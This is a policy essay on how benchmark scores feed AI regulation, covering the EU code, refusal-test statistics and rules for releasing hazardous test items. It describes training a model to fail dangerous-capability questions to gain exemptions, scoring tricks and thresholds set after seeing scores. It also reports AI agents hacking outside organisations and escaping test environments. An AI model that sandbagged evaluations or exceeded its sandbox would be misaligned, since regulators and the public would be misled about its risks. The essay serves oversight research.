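The code does let some outsiders check. After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This resembles the safe harbour Stanford HAI proposed, except that the company writes the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

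### When a low score reduces a developer's duties

A company can also use benchmark scores to qualify for exemptions from some of these duties. The code lets it treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to an older "reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the code came out or have passed a full risk assessment. The company must know enough about how the reference model works, and there must be no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

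The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. The company must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model's scores on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. And the company must know of no difference between the models, in design or safeguards, for example, that would materially increase the risk.

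| Duty | Usual rule for signatories | If the model is "similarly safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Required, unless the company searches and finds nobody qualified | Not required |
| Access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
| New report every six months for the company's most capable models | Required, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk |
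| Public summary of the report | Required where necessary for safety | Not required |

These benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities, so the company wants a low score. It could get the exemption by training the model to fail those particular questions, as with WMDP, or by using a scoring rule that counts refusals as wrong answers.

A saturated benchmark, on which models already score near the maximum, can hide differences in capability. If the reference model and the new model both score 97%, the new one might still be far more capable, because the benchmark has no harder questions to show the difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation. The code asks for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude the most saturated ones. It also requires the company to consider differences that the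 scores don't show, but only those it knows about.

The size of the margin matters too. Without a margin, a new model exactly as capable as the reference model would rarely qualify. If the company runs five benchmarks, each new score has about an even chance of being higher by luck, so the new model would score no higher on all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

But on a 200-question test where both models score around 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 percentage points if their mistakes are unrelated, so a margin wide enough to allow for luck would also let through a real improvement of five points. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. The code asks companies to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but gives no figure for this margin or for the negligible margin of error.

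### How the EU enforces the rules now

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, says the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if the discussions aren't enough.

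The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. This is the best-known case so far, and it concerns the models' actions rather than their benchmark scores. According to Euronews, it raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

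To check scores, regulators need staff who can run tests. The AI Office has appointed a scientific adviser whose work includes model testing, and it can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

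*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access to companies won't be enough, because their safety claims also depend on decisions such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. It proposes a public classification of these decisions, which would make them visible without dictating them.

The code already requires signatories to define measurable risk levels, justify them and record their key decisions for the AI Office. But a company can finalise these levels as late as two weeks before it releases a model. If the model failed 37% of the cinema benchmark in an early run, the company could set its limit at 40%. Anyone who saw only the limit and the final score would think the model had passed a test it could have failed, so the AI Office also needs to know when the company chose the limit.

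### US guidance, joint research and voluntary tests

US federal agencies rely mostly on advice and voluntary testing. In January 2026 NIST published the first public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks for language models and AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers how to choose a benchmark for a stated purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST took comments until 31 March, and the International Network's guidance still linked to the draft in July. In August NIST released another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which offers a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals. Like AI 800-2, it is not binding on developers.

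NIST's AI centre has also helped build a benchmark. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 chemistry questions from Scale AI, with scope and categories based partly on advice from the centre and other government experts. Each question could come from either a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm. AI models answered about 50% correctly on average, and the best about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and 48% with it. Models often recognised that a question could be dangerous but still answered it.

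The 16-point rise is useful to a government because it measures what people gain from a model, not only what the model knows. But it covers only answers to questions, and the trial with laboratory novices suggested that laboratory work may be much harder to help with. DualChem would also make a poor pass-or-fail refusal test, because a model that answers a student's question about purification hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. A rule that penalised every answer would push developers to make their models refuse ordinary chemistry questions. Sehwag's announcement doesn't mention who can access the benchmark's questions.

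*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finished a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyber-attacks. An executive order of 2 June had set the deadline. The aim is to test models before they are released, but developers can decline to take part, as they can with NIST's blind-testing program.

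### What California and New York require companies to publish

Two states have passed disclosure laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must then describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

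New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Neither law requires developers to publish test items or the model's answers. A company could comply with California's law by reporting that its model scored below a danger threshold on a biology benchmark, even if the public could not check the answer key. But the requirement to justify removals is a useful addition because readers learn that something is missing. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers don't require evaluators to disclose this.

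### China's benchmark and the international guidance

In July 2026, a research centre under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it will cover 31 risks and measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will use automated stress tests and human oversight to check for problems such as false statements, data leaks and jailbreaks. The centre wants a standard testing platform that helps industry comply with the rules.

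Companies that help build the benchmark may later have to test their own models on it. They know a lot about how models fail, but they would also gain an advantage by learning what the benchmark measures. MLCommons has the same problem with its members. The state could reduce this advantage by having its own staff write the final test items.

China's 2024 technical requirements for generative AI services set numerical limits for refusal tests. A service should refuse at least 95% of a random sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to decline, and no more than 5% of a similar sample that it ought to answer.

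The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which doesn't include China, published guidance for independent evaluators in the same month. The Network advises them to write down why they are running a test and exactly what they want to measure before they pick a benchmark. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model would help a burglar might end up counting how often it apologizes. The Network therefore recommends comparing automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample, and says automated tests can be particularly valuable for screening alongside periodic human review.

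The guidance should help the Network's members use terms such as construct validity in the same way. But it doesn't cover refusal tests or how to interpret results, so regulators can't use it to decide how many failures are too many.

### How well benchmarks cover the risks in the rules

Even a well-run test can't measure a risk it doesn't include. In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) checked which of 45 mid-level risk categories each of three leading benchmarks of the time covered. The categories group risks listed in eight government frameworks and 16 company policies.

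| Benchmark | Categories covered, out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 | 26% |
| HEx-PHI | 23 | 51% |
| SALAD-Bench | 32 | 71% |

Twenty-one categories were covered by only one of the three benchmarks or by none. None of the three covered discrimination against protected groups, sexual images made without consent, or automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing and criminal justice. Regulators in the EU, the US and China all recognise the last of these as a risk.

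These percentages treat every category as equally important, and a benchmark could cover a category with only a few weak items. A benchmark with a low percentage can still be useful. HarmBench covered the fewest categories but focused unusually heavily on weapons of mass destruction, so it could have been the most relevant of the three to that part of the EU code. The figures are from 2024, and the list leaves out most of the world's governments, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. Their approach of starting from the rules and then looking for tests is still sound. *Bench-2-CoP*, a 2025 study that compared benchmark questions with the EU code itself, also found substantial gaps.

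### A public dashboard for the EU code

In September 2026, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues tried to show how much evidence public tests could provide about the code's four risks. For *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, they ran 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks on 18 models. They excluded answers to the original items from the final scores because the models might have seen those items in training. For the scores, they reworded each item in four ways and also placed it in a made-up work setting with documents and earlier messages.

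Rewording public items is an easy way to get more use out of them, but it doesn't fully solve contamination. The dashboard's code and data are also public, so a developer could train its model on the same kinds of rewording. Rewording can also change what an item tests. In a blind check, a human rater judged that 83% of the sampled changes kept the original harm, with the lowest rate for items on manipulation.

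Users can switch between a model's average score and a "worst-case" score, which counts only its lowest-scoring answer across the five versions of each item. When Emmerson and colleagues made this switch, the 18 models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Some of that drop would happen by chance. If a model answered safely 90% of the time regardless of wording, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five versions right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Its score would fall by 31 points even though no wording was more likely to fool it than any other. The worst-case score shows what a persistent user might get by asking five times, but it isn't good evidence that a model is weak against disguised requests.

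A slider on the dashboard also lets users decide how much a model's general capability should count against it, since a very capable model could do more damage if it misbehaved. The formula is

score(w) = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability and w is the weight that the user chooses, from 0 to 1. Take one model with s = 80 and c = 60, and another with s = 60 and c = 20. At w = 0 the first leads by 80 to 60. At w = 0.5 it has 57 and the second has 69. Both rankings use the same test results, so a regulator that adopted a single index would have to defend its choice of w.

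The dashboard's overview gives Anthropic a score of 73.5 and Mistral 17.9. Both have signed the code, but Emmerson and colleagues warn that the scores don't measure legal compliance. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent.

### What a score can support

How good a benchmark has to be depends on how a regulator uses the result. Screening is the least demanding use. The EU code calls for "lighter-touch" evaluations at chosen points during a model's development, which don't have to meet the code's full standards. A low score on a broad capability test is a reasonable sign that a model needs less attention for now, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance and nobody trained it to fail.

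A high score can also trigger a closer test. For example, a company might decide that any model scoring above 50% on a biology quiz must be tested in a trial with human participants. A false alarm would waste time and money, but a missed danger could be much worse, so it makes sense to set the trigger low. Accidental contamination of the quiz is tolerable because it mostly causes false alarms, whereas contamination of a refusal test could prevent the closer test. A trigger stops being useful once every new model exceeds it, since the company might as well skip the quiz and run the trial.

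Two models' benchmark results are comparable only if testers used the same items, grader and settings for both. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 5% of jailbreak attempts. A company that tries each request once will report a failure rate of 5%, while a company that tries each request ten times and counts a failure if any attempt works will report about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the attempts are independent.

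GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Researchers also often fail to check whether differences in results could be due to chance. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

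A legal limit on benchmark scores requires the most reliable tests, because a company could lose the right to sell its model over a few answers. The EU code doesn't set a limit, but lets each company choose its own risk levels and tells it to add a safety margin for problems such as weak testing and safeguards that people might get around. This suits a field where tests change quickly, but two companies with the same result can reach different decisions.

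### Testing a model against a 10% limit

Imagine a law under which a model may give unsafe answers to no more than 10% of a certain kind of request. A tester sends it 24 requests, the number that MLCommons used for each hazard, and three of the answers are unsafe. The observed rate is 12.5%, which is over the limit. But 24 requests are only a sample of what people might ask, so the true rate could be higher or lower. One common formula for the 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

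(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96. With p = 0.125 and n = 24, the interval runs from about 4% to 31%. The model could be well within the limit or at three times the limit, so the test can't settle whether it complies.

| Unsafe answers | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 24 | 0% | 0% to 14% |
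| 3 of 24 | 12.5% | 4% to 31% |
| 30 of 240 | 12.5% | 9% to 17% |
| 300 of 2,400 | 12.5% | 11% to 14% |

Even a perfect result on 24 requests wouldn't prove that the model complies, because the interval would still reach 14%. If the observed rate stayed at 12.5%, the tester would need about 560 requests before the whole interval was above 10%.

The law could apply the limit to the observed rate alone, without using the interval. With a 10% limit and 24 requests, a model would then pass with two unsafe answers and fail with three. A model with a true rate of 5% would fail about 12% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% would pass about 11% of the time. China's larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. With a 5% limit, a model that wrongly answers 6% of the questions it should refuse would still pass a 300-question test more than a quarter of the time.

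Alternatively, the law could assign the burden of proof. If the developer had to prove that its model complied, the whole confidence interval for its rate of unsafe answers would have to be below 10%, and no model could pass a test with only 24 requests. If the regulator had to prove a violation, the whole interval would have to be above 10%, and a model with five unsafe answers out of 24 (21%) would not be found in violation. Putting the burden on the regulator might be acceptable for insults, but it would be reckless for weapons, where the developer should have to pay for a test large enough to show that the model is safe.

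The interval is valid only if the requests are a random sample of the relevant kind. As with the MLCommons benchmark, sending more requests wouldn't correct the grader's errors. If the true rate were 8% and the grader caught every unsafe answer but also wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones, the measured rate would be about 12.6%. With 2,400 requests, the interval would then probably lie entirely above 10%, and a model that complied with the law would fail.

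A legal limit also gives developers more reason to train their models on the test. If the regulator kept the test items private to prevent this, the law could give a developer whose model failed the right to have an independent expert check the grader's decisions and correct the count.

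## Whether a release protocol should be compulsory

The EU code and the California and New York laws place duties on companies that develop AI models. They don't set rules for which items in a harmful-content benchmark to publish or withhold. Some people have proposed stricter rules on testing and disclosure, but even these would mostly leave that choice to the benchmark's author.

### What people have proposed

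In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) want regulators who rely on benchmark scores to require disclosure of how the benchmark works, but not of items still in use. Any organisation that cites a benchmark score to show that it complies with a regulation would have to disclose how difficult the items are, whether anyone has checked for contamination, the qualifications and pay of the experts who wrote the hardest items, and the date of the last substantial update.

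They base this on a model of how benchmarks wear out. In simplified form,

B(next year) = (1 − δ) × B(this year) + A

B is the benchmark's validity, which here means how well it distinguishes between current models. δ is the share of that validity lost each year, and A is the validity that new items add. Esposito and Zhang assume that publishing live items raises δ, because developers can train on them, and that publishing procedures raises A, because outsiders can hold the owner to account.

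Suppose a benchmark starts with 100 points of validity and its owner adds 20 points a year. If the items are private and the benchmark loses 20% of its validity a year, it stays at 100. If the items are public and it loses 50% a year, it falls to 70 after one year, 55 after two and 47.5 after three. These numbers are invented, and Esposito and Zhang don't measure the loss rate (δ) or the yearly addition (A).

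The model also leaves out the benefit of having outsiders find faulty items once they are published. If outside corrections raised A from 20 to 50, the public benchmark would stay at 100 too. The model doesn't include misuse either. Esposito and Zhang want to protect items only to keep scores accurate, so their argument is no reason to withhold a retired item, even one that contains dangerous advice about weapons.

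An earlier proposal, *No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024), would have AI companies submit their red-teaming results to a central body, along with detailed logs of what they did to fix the problems. The central body would compare models by how much each helped people do something dangerous beyond what the internet already allowed. It would also identify national security threats and organise public disclosure where needed. Reports would come in tiers, as in some industries' incident-reporting systems, and outside watchdogs could also report voluntarily. The proposal relied on a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

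The third proposal is a technical standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for assessing the quality and safety of AI systems that answer text with text. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed it on 20 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore*. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* describes it as focusing on benchmarking and red-teaming, with the aim of making results easier to reproduce and compare. ISO, the international standards body, lists the project as under development, with a working group draft. The project's public summary covers test methods, documentation and the interpretation of results, but doesn't mention releasing test items.

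None of these proposals binds anyone today. Esposito and Zhang's rule would bind companies that use scores to show compliance, and Lee's would bind companies that test their own models. The ISO document would bind people only if a law or contract required them to follow it. All three would leave a university free to write a weapons benchmark and post it online.

### One chemistry benchmark under four kinds of law

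Suppose a university team writes 500 chemistry questions with expert answers, to test whether AI models can give information that could help someone make a toxic weapon. Of the answers, 440 describe ordinary laboratory practice and 60 explain why steps in making dangerous compounds fail. The table shows what could happen under each of the four duties that a law might impose. The time limits and appeal rights are invented for this example.

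| Duty | Who decides what appears | Time allowed | What the public gets | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | The legislature, in advance | 30 days after the team reports a score | All 500 questions and answers | The university, if it wants an exemption |
| Restrict | A government chemist with a list of hazards | 60 days | 440 questions with answers, and scores on all 500 | The university, and people refused access to the other 60 |
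| Follow a documented review | A university committee with an outside chemist | Six weeks | Whatever the committee approves, and its reasons | Nobody, unless the law adds a procedure |
| Deposit | The team | One day to upload the file | Whatever the team chooses | The university, if the regulator wants to share the file |

The duty to publish does the most damage here because it forces the team to release the 60 dangerous answers. Lawmakers could exempt dangerous items, but an official would then have to decide which ones qualify, so in practice the law would need many of the same procedures as a duty to restrict.

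Under the duty to restrict, the outcome depends on how well the government chemist sorts the items. If the chemist gets 5% of them wrong, three dangerous answers will get out and 22 harmless ones will stay private. An appeal can release the harmless answers but can't recall the dangerous ones, so a second chemist should check the items the first one cleared, at least where the subject is close to weapons.

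A compulsory review restricts freedom less, but a careless committee could approve all 500 items and still obey the law. The committee's written reasons would help an investigator later, and knowing this might make members more careful. The committee also has a conflict of interest, because the university wants the attention that a published benchmark brings.

The duty to deposit doesn't prevent misuse, because the team could send the file to the regulator and post the dangerous answers the same day. It is useful when the team publishes only scores and the regulator wants to check the answer key. But it also creates another copy that someone could steal, stored alongside many others. To avoid this, the team could give the regulator only a hash of the file before testing any models. If the regulator later had reason to inspect the file, it could use the hash to check whether anyone had changed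 it.

### Arguments for compulsion

A team that withholds a benchmark's answers can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. This is a good argument for a compulsory pause before release, so that someone outside the team can review the material. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, because a few weeks are enough to get a second opinion. It is also an argument against compulsory publication, because if lawmakers failed to foresee a dangerous item, the team would have to release it and couldn't undo the mistake.

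Another argument is that the people who decide on a release bear little of the harm it causes. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses this for a laboratory releasing an AI model as

U = π − χJ

where π is the laboratory's profit, J is the total harm and χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory itself bears. Suppose publication is worth $20,000 to the university team in grants and reputation, the expected harm is $1 million and the team bears 1% of it. The team comes out $10,000 ahead by publishing, although other people lose $990,000.

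But many of a benchmark's benefits also go to people other than its producer, and Esposito and Zhang argue that producers invest too little in good tests as a result. A team with a harmless refusal test might leave it unpublished because cleaning up the files would take a month and earn little credit. The gap between private and public interests therefore justifies some public involvement, but it can lead authors to publish too little as well as too much.

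Supporters of a compulsory protocol can also point out that voluntary practice is inconsistent. Gray Swan publishes each model's results on biological weapons, while MLCommons publishes only an average across models. Maple and colleagues consulted industry partners and other stakeholders before releasing the MLCommons results, but nothing obliges a start-up to consult anyone. Some of this variation is sensible, because a list of insults needs less protection than an answer key to questions about weapons.

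Inconsistency between teams is most serious when several hold the same dangerous material, since the least cautious one decides for everybody. If ten teams have each worked out the same answer, and each has an independent 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A common rule could prevent this, but a regulator's mistakes would then affect every team. If an official wrongly clears the answer, all ten teams may publish it.

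### Arguments against compulsion, with replies

Laws that stop people from publishing their research limit free speech and academic freedom. US courts are especially suspicious of orders that block publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A ban on publishing expert weapons answers might survive in court if it were narrow and authors could get a quick hearing. A ban covering every "harmful" prompt probably wouldn't, and shouldn't, because it would also cover rude sentences. A duty to publish would also raise a free-speech problem, because it would compel researchers to speak.

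Compulsory review could also be too expensive for small groups. If two chemists each spent 15 minutes per question, reviewing the 500 questions would take 250 hours. Suitable experts are also scarce. Esposito and Zhang used data from micro1, which hires professionals to train and evaluate AI. They found that people in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarcity of credentials earned 35–50% more per hour than in their main jobs.

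A lighter procedure would shorten the review. The team could flag the 60 items it considers dangerous, and the reviewers could check those plus 40 chosen at random from the other 440, which would take 50 hours. If the team had overlooked 20 dangerous items, the random sample would have about an 86% chance of including at least one, and finding one would be a reason to check the rest. The state could also pay for the review. Esposito and Zhang want governments to fund independent evaluation institutes as they fund standards laboratories, and such an institute could review small teams' benchmarks for free.

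Opponents also point out that a national law doesn't stop publication abroad. If three of the ten teams in the earlier example work in other countries, and the other seven obey the law, the chance that somebody publishes falls from 65% to 27% (1 − 0.9³), a smaller reduction than the law's supporters might hope for. The law could also push researchers to publish through foreign partners. The case for a national rule is strongest when few people anywhere could write the same answers.

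A review system can also fall under the control of the companies it is supposed to check. In Esposito and Zhang's model, companies gain more from influencing a benchmark when more depends on its scores and when its design is easier to influence. They can do this without changing any scores, by influencing which items go in and when the owner retires unflattering ones. A legal duty would give companies more to gain from that influence. Many people qualified to review benchmarks work for AI companies, and some would review tests that their employer's model might fail. Consulting industry partners, as Maple and colleagues did, is reasonable when it's voluntary, but if the law required a partner's consent, the partner could delay an embarrassing test.

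Officials have conflicts of interest too, for instance if a test shows that a model their department uses is unsafe. The law could bar reviewers with a stake in the outcome, publish their names and let authors appeal to a court. These protections would reduce the problem but make the system slower and more expensive.

Finally, compulsory secrecy can protect weak safety claims. A company could announce that its model failed only 2% of a weapons test and then say the law forbids it to show anyone the questions. Esposito and Zhang's disclosures would help readers see if such a test was old or too easy. They call transparency "a weak governance instrument", though a necessary first step towards stronger ones. A stronger rule would bar anyone from citing a restricted test as evidence of safety unless an independent reviewer has inspected and rerun it. Companies could still keep the test itself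 private.

### Whom a restriction delays

People who want to restrict material usually hope to delay attackers, but a restriction delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. Commey models this for AI model weights, comparing controlled access, release to selected defenders first, release with safeguards, and release with hardly any safeguards.

Commey assumes that each group outside the controlled system finds a substitute at a constant rate λ. Compared with continued restriction, immediate release adds

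q × e^(−λt)

to a group's expected capability after t years. Here q is how useful the model is to that group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would otherwise still lack a substitute.

In the baseline case, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for defenders, such as software maintainers. Adversaries therefore need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders need about 1.43.

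| Group | Rate λ | Chance of still having no substitute after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Almost 100% |

If the model is equally useful to everyone, releasing it adds more to the defenders' expected capability than to the sophisticated adversaries'. But it helps opportunistic attackers most, because they have few ways to find a substitute. Whether release is a good idea then depends on how much harm these attackers could do, how much the defenders could prevent, and how bad any permanent damage would be. Commey finds that each of the four policies is best under some assumptions, and that how often each is best depends strongly on the ranges chosen for those assumptions. The rates are also assumed, not measured.

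The comparison needs care because benchmarks and models can differ in how useful they are to defenders. A defender can use a released model to find and repair software flaws, but a hospital can't do much with an explanation of why a chemical reaction fails. Restricting the 60 dangerous answers would therefore barely hinder defenders, while keeping the answers from opportunistic attackers. A collection of jailbreaks is closer to Commey's case, because developers and security testers can use it to improve their safeguards.

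Restricting a benchmark also delays people who want to check safety claims. A large AI company can hire chemists to write its own questions, while a student or a small nonprofit usually can't. A rule that lets only well-known institutions see the 60 answers would hardly affect the companies, but it would make their claims harder for others to check.

### The dispute over cryptography research

In December 2026, a dispute in the United States showed how a government can seek limits on sensitive research without a publication law. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. In a joint statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately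 urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

The next day, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the Trump administration did ask for a pause, but it's unclear whether every company agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. The NSA has since disputed the reports of a pause request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

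The companies' own account is more limited. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the companies had promptly reported them to the government and then consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact timeline. The statement doesn't mention a request or agreement to pause. The companies defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

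The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to fix them. But Goldwasser opposes slowing the research itself, since others could make the same discoveries and nobody can assume the mathematics will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The distinction between disclosure and research is still useful for benchmarks, because a law could delay publication of the 60 chemistry answers without stopping anyone from writing them or testing models on them.

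On 30 November, Anthropic published another set of cryptographic results, on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption. Matishak and Martin report that it first shared the work with the government and a group of outside cryptographers. Anthropic said these results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. It therefore published the theoretical results after a review and withheld the methods that threatened encryption in use, roughly as a release protocol based on hazard would recommend.

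Withholding the details left readers unable to tell whether the government's warning referred to the lattice research. Goldwasser wrote two days after the warning that the two were distinct, and the companies confirmed this on 5 December. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, telling people that the matter was urgent but that he couldn't give them all the details yet. People could still act on the warning by switching to the new standards. A similar warning about a model that was easy to jailbreak would also be useful, because customers could choose another model.

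If reports of a pause request are right, the government made it with no published criteria, time limit or appeal. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of the cooperation on encryption.

Supporters of a compulsory protocol could argue that governments will seek limits on publication anyway, and should do so under a law that requires written reasons and gives researchers a right to appeal. But such a law could turn an occasional request, which a company can refuse, into a permanent power. Officials might also keep making informal requests alongside the legal procedure. A useful law would therefore have to require officials to record all requests to withhold research, including informal ones, and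 report the number to the legislature.

### Softer routes

Governments and institutions can encourage a release protocol without making everyone follow one. The options differ mostly in whom they reach.

| Route | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding condition | Researchers with grants | Most companies and self-funded groups | Loss of the grant |
| Conference rule | Authors who want a paper accepted | People who post a file without submitting a paper | Rejection |
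| Procurement rule | Companies that sell to the government | Universities and companies with other customers | Loss of the contract |
| Standard cited in law | Whomever the law names | Everyone else | Set by the law |

A funding condition would suit the chemistry team best because it would apply before anyone wrote the 60 dangerous answers. The funder could ask for a release plan in the grant application and budget for the 50 hours of review. A conference receives a benchmark only when it is finished and perhaps already online. NeurIPS would also have to change its current rules, which favour publication.

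A procurement rule could deal with weak safety claims without restricting what universities publish. For example, a health ministry buying a chatbot could require the seller to let an outside reviewer rerun the seller's private tests. Sellers would have a commercial reason to agree. The rule should allow small suppliers to share a reviewer, because otherwise it could favour the largest companies.

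Lawmakers could also refer to a standard such as ISO/IEC 42119-8 instead of writing the technical rules themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a company that follows certain official standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Standards committees can update a document faster than most legislatures can amend a law. But relying on a standard gives the committee some of the legislature's power, and companies can afford to send more experts to it than charities or universities can. ISO/IEC 42119-8 would need a section on releasing test items before a law could use it this way.

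These routes don't cover a privately funded group that publishes dangerous answers on its own website, because it has no grant to lose and may not care about conferences or government contracts. Only a law that applies to everyone would cover such a group, and that law could be much narrower if the other routes covered most ordinary benchmarks.

### Limits by hazard, deadlines and expiry dates

A narrow law would sort material by the expected harm from releasing it. Authors could publish insults and similar requests without asking anyone. Someone with a new jailbreak might have to notify the affected developers and wait a set period before publishing it. Only expert answers that could help people make weapons, or cause harm on a similar scale, would need approval before release. In the chemistry case, the team could publish the 440 ordinary items immediately, and the law would apply only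 to the other 60.

The law should classify material by what a reader could do with it, not by subject alone. A question about chemical weapons may contain nothing useful to an attacker, while a dull-looking note about temperature could supply a missing step. The law should also include examples of items that are and aren't covered, to guide authors.

Reviewers also need a deadline, and the law has to specify what happens if they miss it. For a jailbreak, the author could be free to publish once the waiting period is over. For the 60 chemistry answers, automatic publication would be reckless, since weapons advice could be released because an overworked office missed the deadline. Those cases could instead go to a second reviewer or a judge, who would have two weeks to decide.

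Commey's model can help to set the waiting period for a jailbreak. Commey considers a period in which selected defenders get the material before its public release. They gain a head start only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the period ends. If the defenders finish at rate μ, the adversaries find a substitute at rate λ and the period lasts τ, the chance of this under Commey's assumptions is

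μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose that, on average, a developer takes a month to fix a jailbreak and skilled attackers take three months to find it themselves. The chance that the fix comes first is about 55% with a waiting period of one month and 74% with three months. Extending the period to a year raises it only to 75%, because the developer or the attackers will almost certainly have finished within the first three months. A longer wait could still keep the jailbreak from unskilled people, but independent testers wouldn't have it either.

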